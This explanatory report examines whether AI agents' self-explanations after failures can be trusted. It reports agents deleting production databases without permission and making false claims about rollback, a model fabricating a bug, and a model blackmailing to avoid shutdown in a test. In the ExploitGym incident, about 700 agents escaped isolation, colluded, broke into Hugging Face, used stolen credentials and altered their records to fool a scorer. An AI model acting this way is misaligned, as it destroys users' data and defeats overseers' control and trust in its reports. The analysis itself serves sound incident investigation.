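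The model also sometimes confessed to violations that hadn't happened. Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. The deletion example involved both a vague instruction and an unnoticed link. If the software had requested a confession before anyone noticed the missing files, the agent might well have reported that it had followed every instruction.

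OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and trained the model with relatively little computing power and data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training confessions into the model that does the work could in theory make it worse at its main task, and proposes putting the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model works. A safety team could then make the reporter as suspicious as the team liked without changing the model's ordinary behaviour, but reviewers would still have to deal with the false confessions that an overly suspicious reporter produced.

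### Admitting a violation and knowing its cause

OpenAI's main example is a letter in which sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, and some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. The model, or anyone else, could have found this out by recounting the words.

The confession, at least as OpenAI paraphrases it, does not explain why the model added false counts. OpenAI writes in a caption that the model did so to trick the grader, but in the reasoning trace the model wrote that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. The model might have meant the counts to deceive, or it might have written down its targets as it went along. Without a stated reason, the confession can't settle which happened. OpenAI similarly says that confessions focus on whether a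 model broke its instructions, while the reasoning trace can show how it got there.

This limitation is likely to persist because of how OpenAI trained the confessions. A judge can check an admission against the instructions and the answer, but these contain no evidence of what happened inside the network. Training can therefore reward a model for correctly admitting that it broke a rule much more reliably than for correctly explaining why.

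Some training does bring models' reports closer to their motives. *Split Personality Training* describes a study by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, though they hadn't been trained to do so. The experimenters could check the answers against a known objective, which investigators of a real incident don't have.

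A model can also admit to something it did not do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 received 27 long transcripts of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created a fake one. The researchers asked Haiku for a progress summary and scored each summary from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents it as real). A version they had trained to write short ethical reflections when interrupted during a task averaged 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary version. The training made the summaries more honest, but Haiku needed only to read the transcript to know what had happened.

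### Which internal states a report can reach

Most of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, concerns a more basic question: which parts of a model's internal activity can influence what it says about itself? They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

word scores = W × J × h

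Here h is the list of activations at one layer. J estimates how a small change in those activations would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later. W converts the final layer's activations into a score for each word. The researchers averaged J over a thousand texts, so a high score means the model is generally ready to output the word, even if it isn't about to.

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the activity that the lens can pick out. It typically holds about 25 words at once and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". They replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model said it had thought of rugby.

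The researchers then split the representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent, even though it contained about 93 per cent of the variation. A model's report therefore seems to depend on a small part of its representation of a concept.

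Some steps in a calculation reach the J-space. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so a model could plausibly report these results. It may not be able to report how it got 21 from 4 and 17. The two routes behind 36 + 59 seem like processing that a report would miss, but this is an inference from separate studies of different models.

Asking a model a question can also change what it is able to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model text with lines of a regular length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and altering any line counts there didn't affect the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, or 65 after they altered the count. It had used the line length all along, but the question brought the length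 into a form the model could report. In an incident review, an agent's correct answer about a fact therefore doesn't show that the agent had the fact in a reportable form when it acted.

The researchers also gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. The lens had shown "Spanish" during both tasks, although only the report depended on that representation. This should worry investigators more than the previous result, because it shows that an internal state can be present and available to report without causing the behaviour they are investigating.

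The model may also leave out a state it could have reported. When the researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to choose an option it normally rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. In 88 per cent of these cases, the model still argued for the forced choice.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they are related. The researchers can't make sense of some of its readings, and they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. Anthropic says that most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

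The company also invited outside experts to respond. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, so they were already close to its ideas. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the Anthropic report was still changing as they prepared their commentary, partly in response to their questions.

During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" as it began to write the fabrication. Gurnee and colleagues treat "panic" as an emotional reaction, but the word may have had nothing to do with the model's state, because programmers also call a kernel crash a panic and the model had been looking for kernel bugs. Even if the word did reflect something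 like alarm, a reading alone can't show that the alarm led to the fabrication.

Researchers can test such a link by removing the state and running the model again. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers removed the patterns for these words. This counterfactual test gives much better evidence of a cause than asking the model would, but it requires access to the model's activations, which an outside investigator of a commercial system will rarely have without the developer's help.

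## Case reports in which users asked the failed system why

When an agent deletes people's data, they usually have little more than a chat window to investigate with, so they ask the agent what happened. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, the system's answer became a large part of the news coverage. Two incidents involved deleted databases and one involved a suspended chatbot. In each case, at least some other evidence is available to compare with the answer.

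### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with the agent and posted about it on X as he went. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the application's live database.

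Lemkin's question to the agent already contained the accusation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, listed the instructions it had broken and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to rate the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier saved state because it had destroyed every version.

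That last statement was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin wrote on 19 July that Replit had been wrong and "the rollback did work".

Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that undid both code and database changes, but the passage referred to the "development environment", so it might not have reassured someone worried about live data. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this. The article was describing Lemkin's screenshots, so these "logs" were probably the agent's chat messages, in which case the magazine mistook a post-hoc explanation for an action log.

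Some of the agent's other statements needed checking. Tom's Hardware attributes the count of lost records (1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies) to the agent's admission. Lemkin's company later repeated these figures and may have verified them, but he also complained that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as saying "I destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been building the application for little more than a week. The agent was exaggerating the damage unless the records had taken much longer to compile.

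The claim that the agent panicked spread widely. SFist (2025) stated it as fact in a headline. In its own review of the incident, SaaStr put the word in quotation marks but still treated panic as a cause, writing that the AI "panicked" after seeing empty query results and then ran destructive commands. Yet SaaStr considered the biggest issue to be that the test and live versions of the application shared a single database, which gave the agent direct access to live data while it was developing the software.

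Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted live data and said this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. These changes would help whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

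The agent's answer did contain a more useful lead. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent said it had seen an empty database and assumed its change would be safe. An agent that mistakes an empty query result for an empty database may run a destructive command because there seems to be no data to delete. That would be an ordinary error, and an investigator could check in the action log whether the queries really came back empty.

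### Whether the Replit agent lied

Lemkin and many reporters described the false claim about the rollback as a lie or part of a cover-up. SaaStr's review does too, but it also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. That lack of information is enough to explain the error without any intent to conceal. Fortune wrote that the agent may have made up its answer or may not have known about the recovery options.

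Lemkin had some reason to be suspicious, since he had already complained that the agent was faking data and reports and misrepresenting a test. But later retellings made the story tidier than the evidence supports. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, says that the agent deleted the database "and then denied doing it", but Lemkin's screenshots show that it admitted the deletion as soon as he asked.

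Lemkin's questioning may also have shaped the agent's answers. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that Lemkin repeatedly pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up, and had it write an apology to Replit. An agent that has just called itself a catastrophic failure is also more likely to keep describing itself that way. Goedecke says his account is an inference from Lemkin's posts, and Lemkin did not publish all his prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much the questioning contributed.

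The admission did not stop the agent from breaking the code freeze again either. Lemkin reported a new violation on 20 July, two days after the agent had confessed to the earlier one.

Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better, the same things would have happened, but he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database. SaaStr writes that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery". The clearest danger in this incident came from the agent's wrong statement about the state of the system, which one rollback attempt could test. There is no sign that the agent's claim that it had panicked led anyone to make the wrong repair.

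### Grok, August 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers questions from its own account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. On 11 August 2025, X suspended that account for less than half an hour. When it came back, users asked Grok what had happened and received different answers:

- One user learned that the cause was "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed, according to Gizmodo.
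- Others read that Grok had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, as reported in AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).
- BOOM found an answer in French that blamed mass complaints about crime statistics Grok had quoted, and one in Portuguese that suggested "bugs or mass reports".
- NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes a denial that any suspension had taken place, in which Grok called a screenshot of it fake.

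Musk confirmed the suspension, so Grok's denial was false. Its other answers are harder to rule out. In Hürriyet Daily News's version of the AFP report, Musk calls the suspension "just a dumb error" and says that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He could have found out the reason, but he also had an interest in playing the matter down. X and xAI published no official explanation. Musk's remark is also compatible with some of Grok's answers, because a filter that wrongly reacted to the posts about Gaza would have been a dumb error too.

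Some outlets nevertheless accepted one of the answers. The New Arab's headline, *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025), presents the Gaza explanation as the cause. The article does establish that Grok made such posts shortly before the suspension, which fits the explanation but does not confirm it. Gizmodo's article is about how unreliable Grok's accounts were, yet it says that X itself described the cause as "inappropriate posts". The only source it quotes for that phrase is a reply by Grok. Al-Sibai wrote in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* that nobody knew what had happened.

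In a longer explanation to an AFP reporter, Grok also wrote that a July update had loosened its filters to make it "more engaging" and less "politically correct", and that this had led it to speak bluntly about Gaza. The reporter could not check this against xAI's records, as the company's engineers could. Grok could have had information about such a change only from text available to it, such as its instructions or news reports.

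This case provides less evidence than the other two about whether models understand their own behaviour. Users were asking Grok why X had suspended it, and the company made that decision outside the chatbot. Even a model with perfect insight into its own processing would have had to guess. The incident is useful because so many people asked. Together they unintentionally ran something like the repeated trials that researchers use, and anyone could see that Grok's answers contradicted each other. In the two database incidents, each user published one agent's explanation, with no other answers to compare it with.

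### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the commercial tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

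According to Crane, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups attached to the volume.

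On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on Monday.

Before then, Crane had asked the agent why it had done it. It answered with several paragraphs of self-accusation, including "I violated every principle I was given". Crane published the text as a confession and told readers, "This is the agent on the record, in writing." The text was an answer to an upset user, unlike the confessions that OpenAI trained a model to produce and rewarded for honesty.

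### What the PocketOS agent confessed to

The confession mixes statements that need very different evidence.

| Kind of statement | What the agent wrote, in short | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Nobody asked it to delete anything | The chat history |
| Event | It did not read Railway's documentation | The action log |
| Event | It did not check whether the volume was shared between environments | The action log |
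| Rule | It should never guess | The project's instructions |
| Rule | It should never run destructive git commands unless the user asks | Cursor's instructions |
| Intention | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The reasoning trace and repeated runs |
| Intention | It decided to delete the volume to "fix" the credentials | The reasoning trace and repeated runs |
| Intention | It did not understand what it was doing | No obvious check |

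The statements about events are probably the most reliable, because the agent could read the conversation and its own earlier commands. Crane published the deletion command, and Railway confirmed receiving it. But Crane did not publish a full action log, so outsiders can't check whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up the volume first.

The agent could also copy the rules from its context. Crane writes that the rules it quoted were consistent with the published wording of Cursor's instructions and with his own project's rules. But the rule about destructive commands concerns git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. The agent argued that the rule applied anyway because deleting a database is far worse than the git commands it covers. That is a reasonable view of the rule's purpose, but the agent composed the argument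 after the deletion. Checking its claim that it had violated "every" principle would require its complete instructions.

Crane concluded that the agent had explained exactly which safety rules it "ignored", but the agent's answer does not establish that. An agent may quote a rule accurately because a question has drawn attention to it, even if the rule had no influence on the earlier command. Similarly, in Anthropic's line-length experiment, the model represented a number in a form it could report only after the researchers asked about it.

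The statements about what the agent guessed and decided sound most like an explanation, but they have the least support. They also fit together poorly, because an agent that guessed its command would affect only staging had at least some idea of what it was doing. The claim about guessing is still worth investigating. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent got the volume's identifier. If the agent copied it from a staging file, it quite likely did assume that the command would affect only staging, but that assumption is much harder to believe if it found the volume in a list that labelled it as production.

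The agent also did not mention in its confession that it had taken a token from an unrelated file, which was arguably its most alarming step and the one that made the deletion possible. It left out the token's wide permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups. It blamed its own conduct throughout, so a reader with only the confession would not learn that another company's design contributed to the loss.

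### The causes outside the PocketOS agent

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the essential point, that the interface accepted a valid token and deleted the volume at once. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same request directly got no such delay. Within days, Railway extended the delay to these direct requests. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) introduced the change with the words "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a common tool for sending such requests).

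The two sides disagree about the token. Crane says that he created it to manage web addresses, that Railway never warned him it could also delete data, and that every Railway token has complete access. Abdelwahab replies that the company offers tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, since one limited to the project but not to staging could presumably still have reached the live volume.

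They also differ about the backups. Railway's *Backups*, a page of the company's documentation, states that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which supports Crane's complaint that the copies were no safer than the original. But Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the old deletion route also removed the entries for the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable on the screen. As in the Replit incident, people therefore thought the data was gone when it could still be recovered. This time the mistake came from an ordinary interface and from Railway's failure to give Crane a clear answer for more than 30 hours.

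Crane and Railway both have interests to protect. Crane had contacted lawyers, and he says little about his decision to rely on backups whose limits were in the documentation. Railway was promoting tools for AI agents and had reason to present the deletion as a fault in an old part of its system. Where the two accounts agree, they are convincing partly because each side could check what the other admitted or claimed.

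Railway's post also describes the agent's reasoning. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated." Railway's servers would have recorded the request and the token, but not a decision. He may have taken the idea from Crane's post, where both Crane and the agent describe the deletion as an attempt to fix the credentials. If so, Railway's account looks independent but repeats part of the agent's confession.

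### How the press treated the PocketOS confession

Several outlets treated the agent's confession as if it established the cause of the deletion. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, wrote for Euronews that the agent's explanation "showed" it had disregarded a key safeguard. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* quoted the agent in its headline, although the article makes the sounder point that permissions determine how much damage an agent can do. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* called the answer a "blunt confession" and described the deletion as the agent following its "own internal logic".

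Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) goes further and vouches for the agent's answer, saying, "Surprisingly, it did not hallucinate." The article praises the agent's detailed analysis of the guardrails it had ignored, but gives no evidence that the answer is accurate beyond the answer itself.

The same article contains details that are not in Crane's post. It says that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", failed to verify an "environment" tag and bypassed a "soft delete" feature, which delays deletion so that a user can undo it. According to Railway, however, the interface the agent used had no delayed deletion to bypass. The other two details may have come from another source, but neither is in Crane's text of the confession. The article therefore appears to have misreported the agent's account, which it had certified as accurate.

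A short entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), instead attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The monitor labels this summary as AI-generated and warns that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Crane does not say that the agent misunderstood its task. Researchers who later count incidents by cause could still record this AI-generated explanation of the agent's behaviour.

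Other journalists were sceptical. Landymore warned in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane's version was "not wholly reliable" because it relied heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* discussed the answer under the heading "Confessing without understanding" and mentioned that AI agents can flatter or appease their users. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that a chatbot "can't actually confess to anything" and asked why anyone would trust it to assign blame after a major mistake. The writer added that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

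These articles are few, and their striking headlines made them easy to find, so they can't show what most of the press did. They do show that some journalists treated the confession itself as news. Even the sceptical articles quoted it at length, and most readers probably saw the agent's words before they read anything about token permissions.

### The founder's own diagnosis

Crane's conclusions are evidence against the idea that an AI's confession distracts people from other causes. He published the confession and featured it in his title, yet he wrote, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API." He blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe.

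His five demands follow from that diagnosis, and none of them depends on whether the agent really guessed. He wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with limited permissions, backups stored separately from the original data, and published commitments on recovery. He also wanted companies to stop relying on written instructions to the model as their only safeguard.

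He did use the confession to criticise Cursor. The agent had admitted breaking Cursor's safety instructions, and he argued that this showed the instructions had failed. He could have made nearly the same argument without the admission, by comparing the instructions with the deletion command. The confession made the case more vivid and may have brought it more attention, but it added little evidence.

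Something similar happened at Replit, where the company changed access to the database and nobody tried to train the agent not to panic. In both incidents, the people making the repairs looked for causes beyond the agent's account of its motives. They were technically knowledgeable, and the outside causes were easy to see once someone looked. The risk of being misled may be greater when the cause is obscure, or when the only people involved are the ones who received the explanation.

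### Apologies for things that never happened

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked ChatGPT to account for things it had not done. Besides the giraffe example, she complained that it had advised her to trade a cow for three beans. It apologised to her and her mother, and confessed to "overly optimistic assumptions about the beans' potential". When she accused it of releasing cloned tyrannosaurs in Central Park, it expressed regret and said that a fleet of robotic ducks was leading them out.

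These requests were so absurd that ChatGPT may have been joining in the joke, so the most ordinary example is the most informative. Shane complained that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season. It had given no such advice, but it apologised and said it had used general timing better suited to frost-sensitive crops such as tomatoes and beans. A gardener would find this explanation believable.

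Shane started a new conversation with no history each time, so ChatGPT had no earlier advice to consult. Her demonstration is more conclusive than the three incidents in one respect, because she knew the behaviour had never occurred. But she gives only a few examples and, unlike Wu in the swapped-preference test, does not report how often the model questioned the premise.

AI Weirdness concludes that any apology or self-reflection from a chatbot is meaningless, but its demonstration supports only the narrower claim that a detailed and sensible explanation is no evidence that the behaviour took place. The PocketOS agent had access to a real transcript, so some of what it wrote could be correct.

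Shane's point about promises is better supported. ChatGPT promised to tailor its advice more closely to radishes in future, but nothing from that exchange would carry over to her next conversation or to anyone else's. Even within one conversation, a promise may not hold. Crane describes an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands.

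### The limits of case reports

All three incidents attracted attention because they were dramatic. If an agent deletes a folder, correctly reports that it followed a link and helps to restore the files, few people are likely to write about it, so we can't tell from published stories how common such cases are. An agent that says it panicked is also more quotable than one that answers "I don't know why I did that", so news reports probably exaggerate how often agents accuse themselves.

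Replit confirmed that its agent deleted the data, and Railway confirmed the command it received, but the public knows what the agents said only because Lemkin and Crane posted it. The Register referred to "what appear to be" Replit messages. Gizmodo noticed missing spaces and odd punctuation in the PocketOS confession, which are unusual in chatbot output. Copying the text could easily have caused these errors, and they are no reason to suspect Crane of inventing the confession, but readers have no original to compare it with. Some of Grok's posts were public, but Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the Gaza explanation.

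Without a comparison group, the reports also can't show whether the agent's claim delayed Lemkin's recovery, since that depends on how soon he would have tried the rollback if he had never asked. Neither founder published a reasoning trace from the moment of the deletion or reported rerunning the agent under changed conditions. A proper review would have tried to obtain both. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what made the two deletions possible, but not why either agent issued its command.

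## The on-site investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

After a much larger incident in July 2026, three outside researchers were able to read in bulk the reasoning that agents had written before they acted, which was missing from the database cases. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

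In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out why the agents acted as they did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, and cared less about stealing answers. A month earlier, OpenAI had publicly given a different motive. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote and what they then did.

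### Three visits and a growing pile of records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's commands, their results and its raw reasoning trace. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and roughly 63,000 were individual messages. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions.

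The investigators had much less to work with at first. On their first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries, then added 200 more transcripts and the full message board before the visit ended. Staff had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have favoured agents that fitted OpenAI's existing view of events. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. The final batch of 1,196 transcripts came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, so it depended less on anyone's theory of what had happened.

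The messages were hard to understand without the transcripts. "PHASEONE", a word all over the board, was the name of an agent, but until the third visit the investigators thought it referred to a phase of some joint project.

### From traces to a motive

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent submits a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target software, as proof that it broke in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, so they had little reason to steal the answers. Many agents had also concluded that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no genuine solution to steal.

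The agents' behaviour also suggested that their goal involved the scorer. In the two days before the attack, most activity on the board was about how to make a cheat look legitimate. Some agents risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Their willingness to give up their own chance of passing is better evidence of a goal than a statement of that goal would be.

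To count the reasons, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They had AI agents read the transcripts and label every reason they found, so one of the 100 could have several.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts from a private dataset | 89 |
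| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to show which motive ranked first. The ranking depends on a further step, in which the AI reader chose one primary motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could want the records for what they revealed about scoring. They did not have time to inspect the labels carefully.

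The 100 agents were also joining a plan that others had proposed. Many could have read about the scorer on the board before they joined, and adopted that reason along with the plan. JAN183411, an agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators, wrote about retrieving earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task, which sounds closer to looking for a solution. The investigators add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The evidence supports "chiefly to understand the scorer" as a description of the reasons these agents gave, but it doesn't clearly separate that motive from looking for answers.

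### The account that came first

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database", and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It also said the models had inferred that Hugging Face potentially hosted solutions. Fortune (2026) was more definite, writing that the models had "correctly surmised" that Hugging Face maintained the solutions.

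OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and they were a reasonable reading of what the agents had done. Its later technical report lists private files that the agents took, including a 731 MB file from CyberGym, a very similar test. A record of that download is equally consistent with looking for answers and looking for clues about scoring. Stealing answers is also a familiar reason to break into a place that might hold an exam, so few readers would have looked for another explanation.

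The first explanation persisted after the investigation. On 26 August, the day the independent findings came out, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The report also describes attempts to trick the evaluator, but it still presents the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Small (2026) repeated this account in Entrepreneur the next day. The account is partly right, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or in records of other attempts, but it leaves out the reason that appeared most often.

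The two motives suggest somewhat different fixes. If the agents were trying to steal answers, the company should guard its answer keys. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer they did not understand, the company should also review what it tells them about scoring and remove tasks that nobody can solve. Stronger isolation, which OpenAI promised, would help in either case.

### A check that OpenAI never ran

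The agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained its flag through the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen a generated flag, because they expected the second model to find the evidence in its transcript. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had generated.

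The agents' behaviour makes little sense without this mistaken belief. A log of their actions would show them obtaining the right answer, failing to submit it, and then spending days breaking into other systems. An investigator who knew how the scoring worked would see no benefit in this, and might infer that the agents wanted access for its own sake. The traces suggest a more ordinary reason, which investigators could not have deduced from the design of the test because the test had no such check.

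The belief also appears in some board messages. One refers to the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", which an outsider would struggle to interpret. The traces show what the phrase meant to the agents and why it led them to look for information about scoring.

The belief also changes how an investigator would interpret the agents' attempts to alter their own records, which look like an effort to hide from people. In every case the investigators saw, the purpose stated in the traces was to fool the automated scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because an altered transcript would also mislead a human reader.

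The agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search of all the transcripts found no sign that they had shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wrote about whether anyone was logging its thoughts. This openness makes the traces more credible, but they may still be incomplete, because the hint experiments showed that a trace can omit what drove a choice. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That may have been why it continued, or it may have been a justification for something it would have done anyway.

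### No chance to rerun the main model

A counterfactual test could have helped to settle the question. An investigator could give the same model the same impossible tasks, tell it truthfully that nobody would check how it had obtained the flag, and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators had access to Sol, but they report no such test.

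One agent's behaviour came close to a natural test. PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark where investigators redacted part of its name) sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software it had to attack. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack on Hugging Face. Its transcript ends shortly afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of budget.

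OpenAI's report contains evidence about causes that does not depend on the agents' stated reasons. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. This fits the agents' talk of impossible tasks, although hard tasks probably also kept agents working longer, giving them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

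After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The comparison did not vary what the agents believed about the scorer, so it can't show how much that belief contributed to the attack.

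### One of the models involved read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 50 hours for each million, so the three investigators could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided. Sol ran twelve searches across every transcript, each for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated each example from 1 to 5. More Sol agents then read the top-rated examples, along with a random selection of others, and wrote up conclusions. The investigators read these reports, many board messages and parts of transcripts, usually those Sol had pointed out.

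Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which three to six were genuine. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators as saying the analysis agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

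Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent had downplayed the behavior on purpose.

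The investigators could not rule out that Sol was deliberately deceiving them, however. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they worried that reading about agents working together against their developer's wishes might make it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

### Over-trust at one remove

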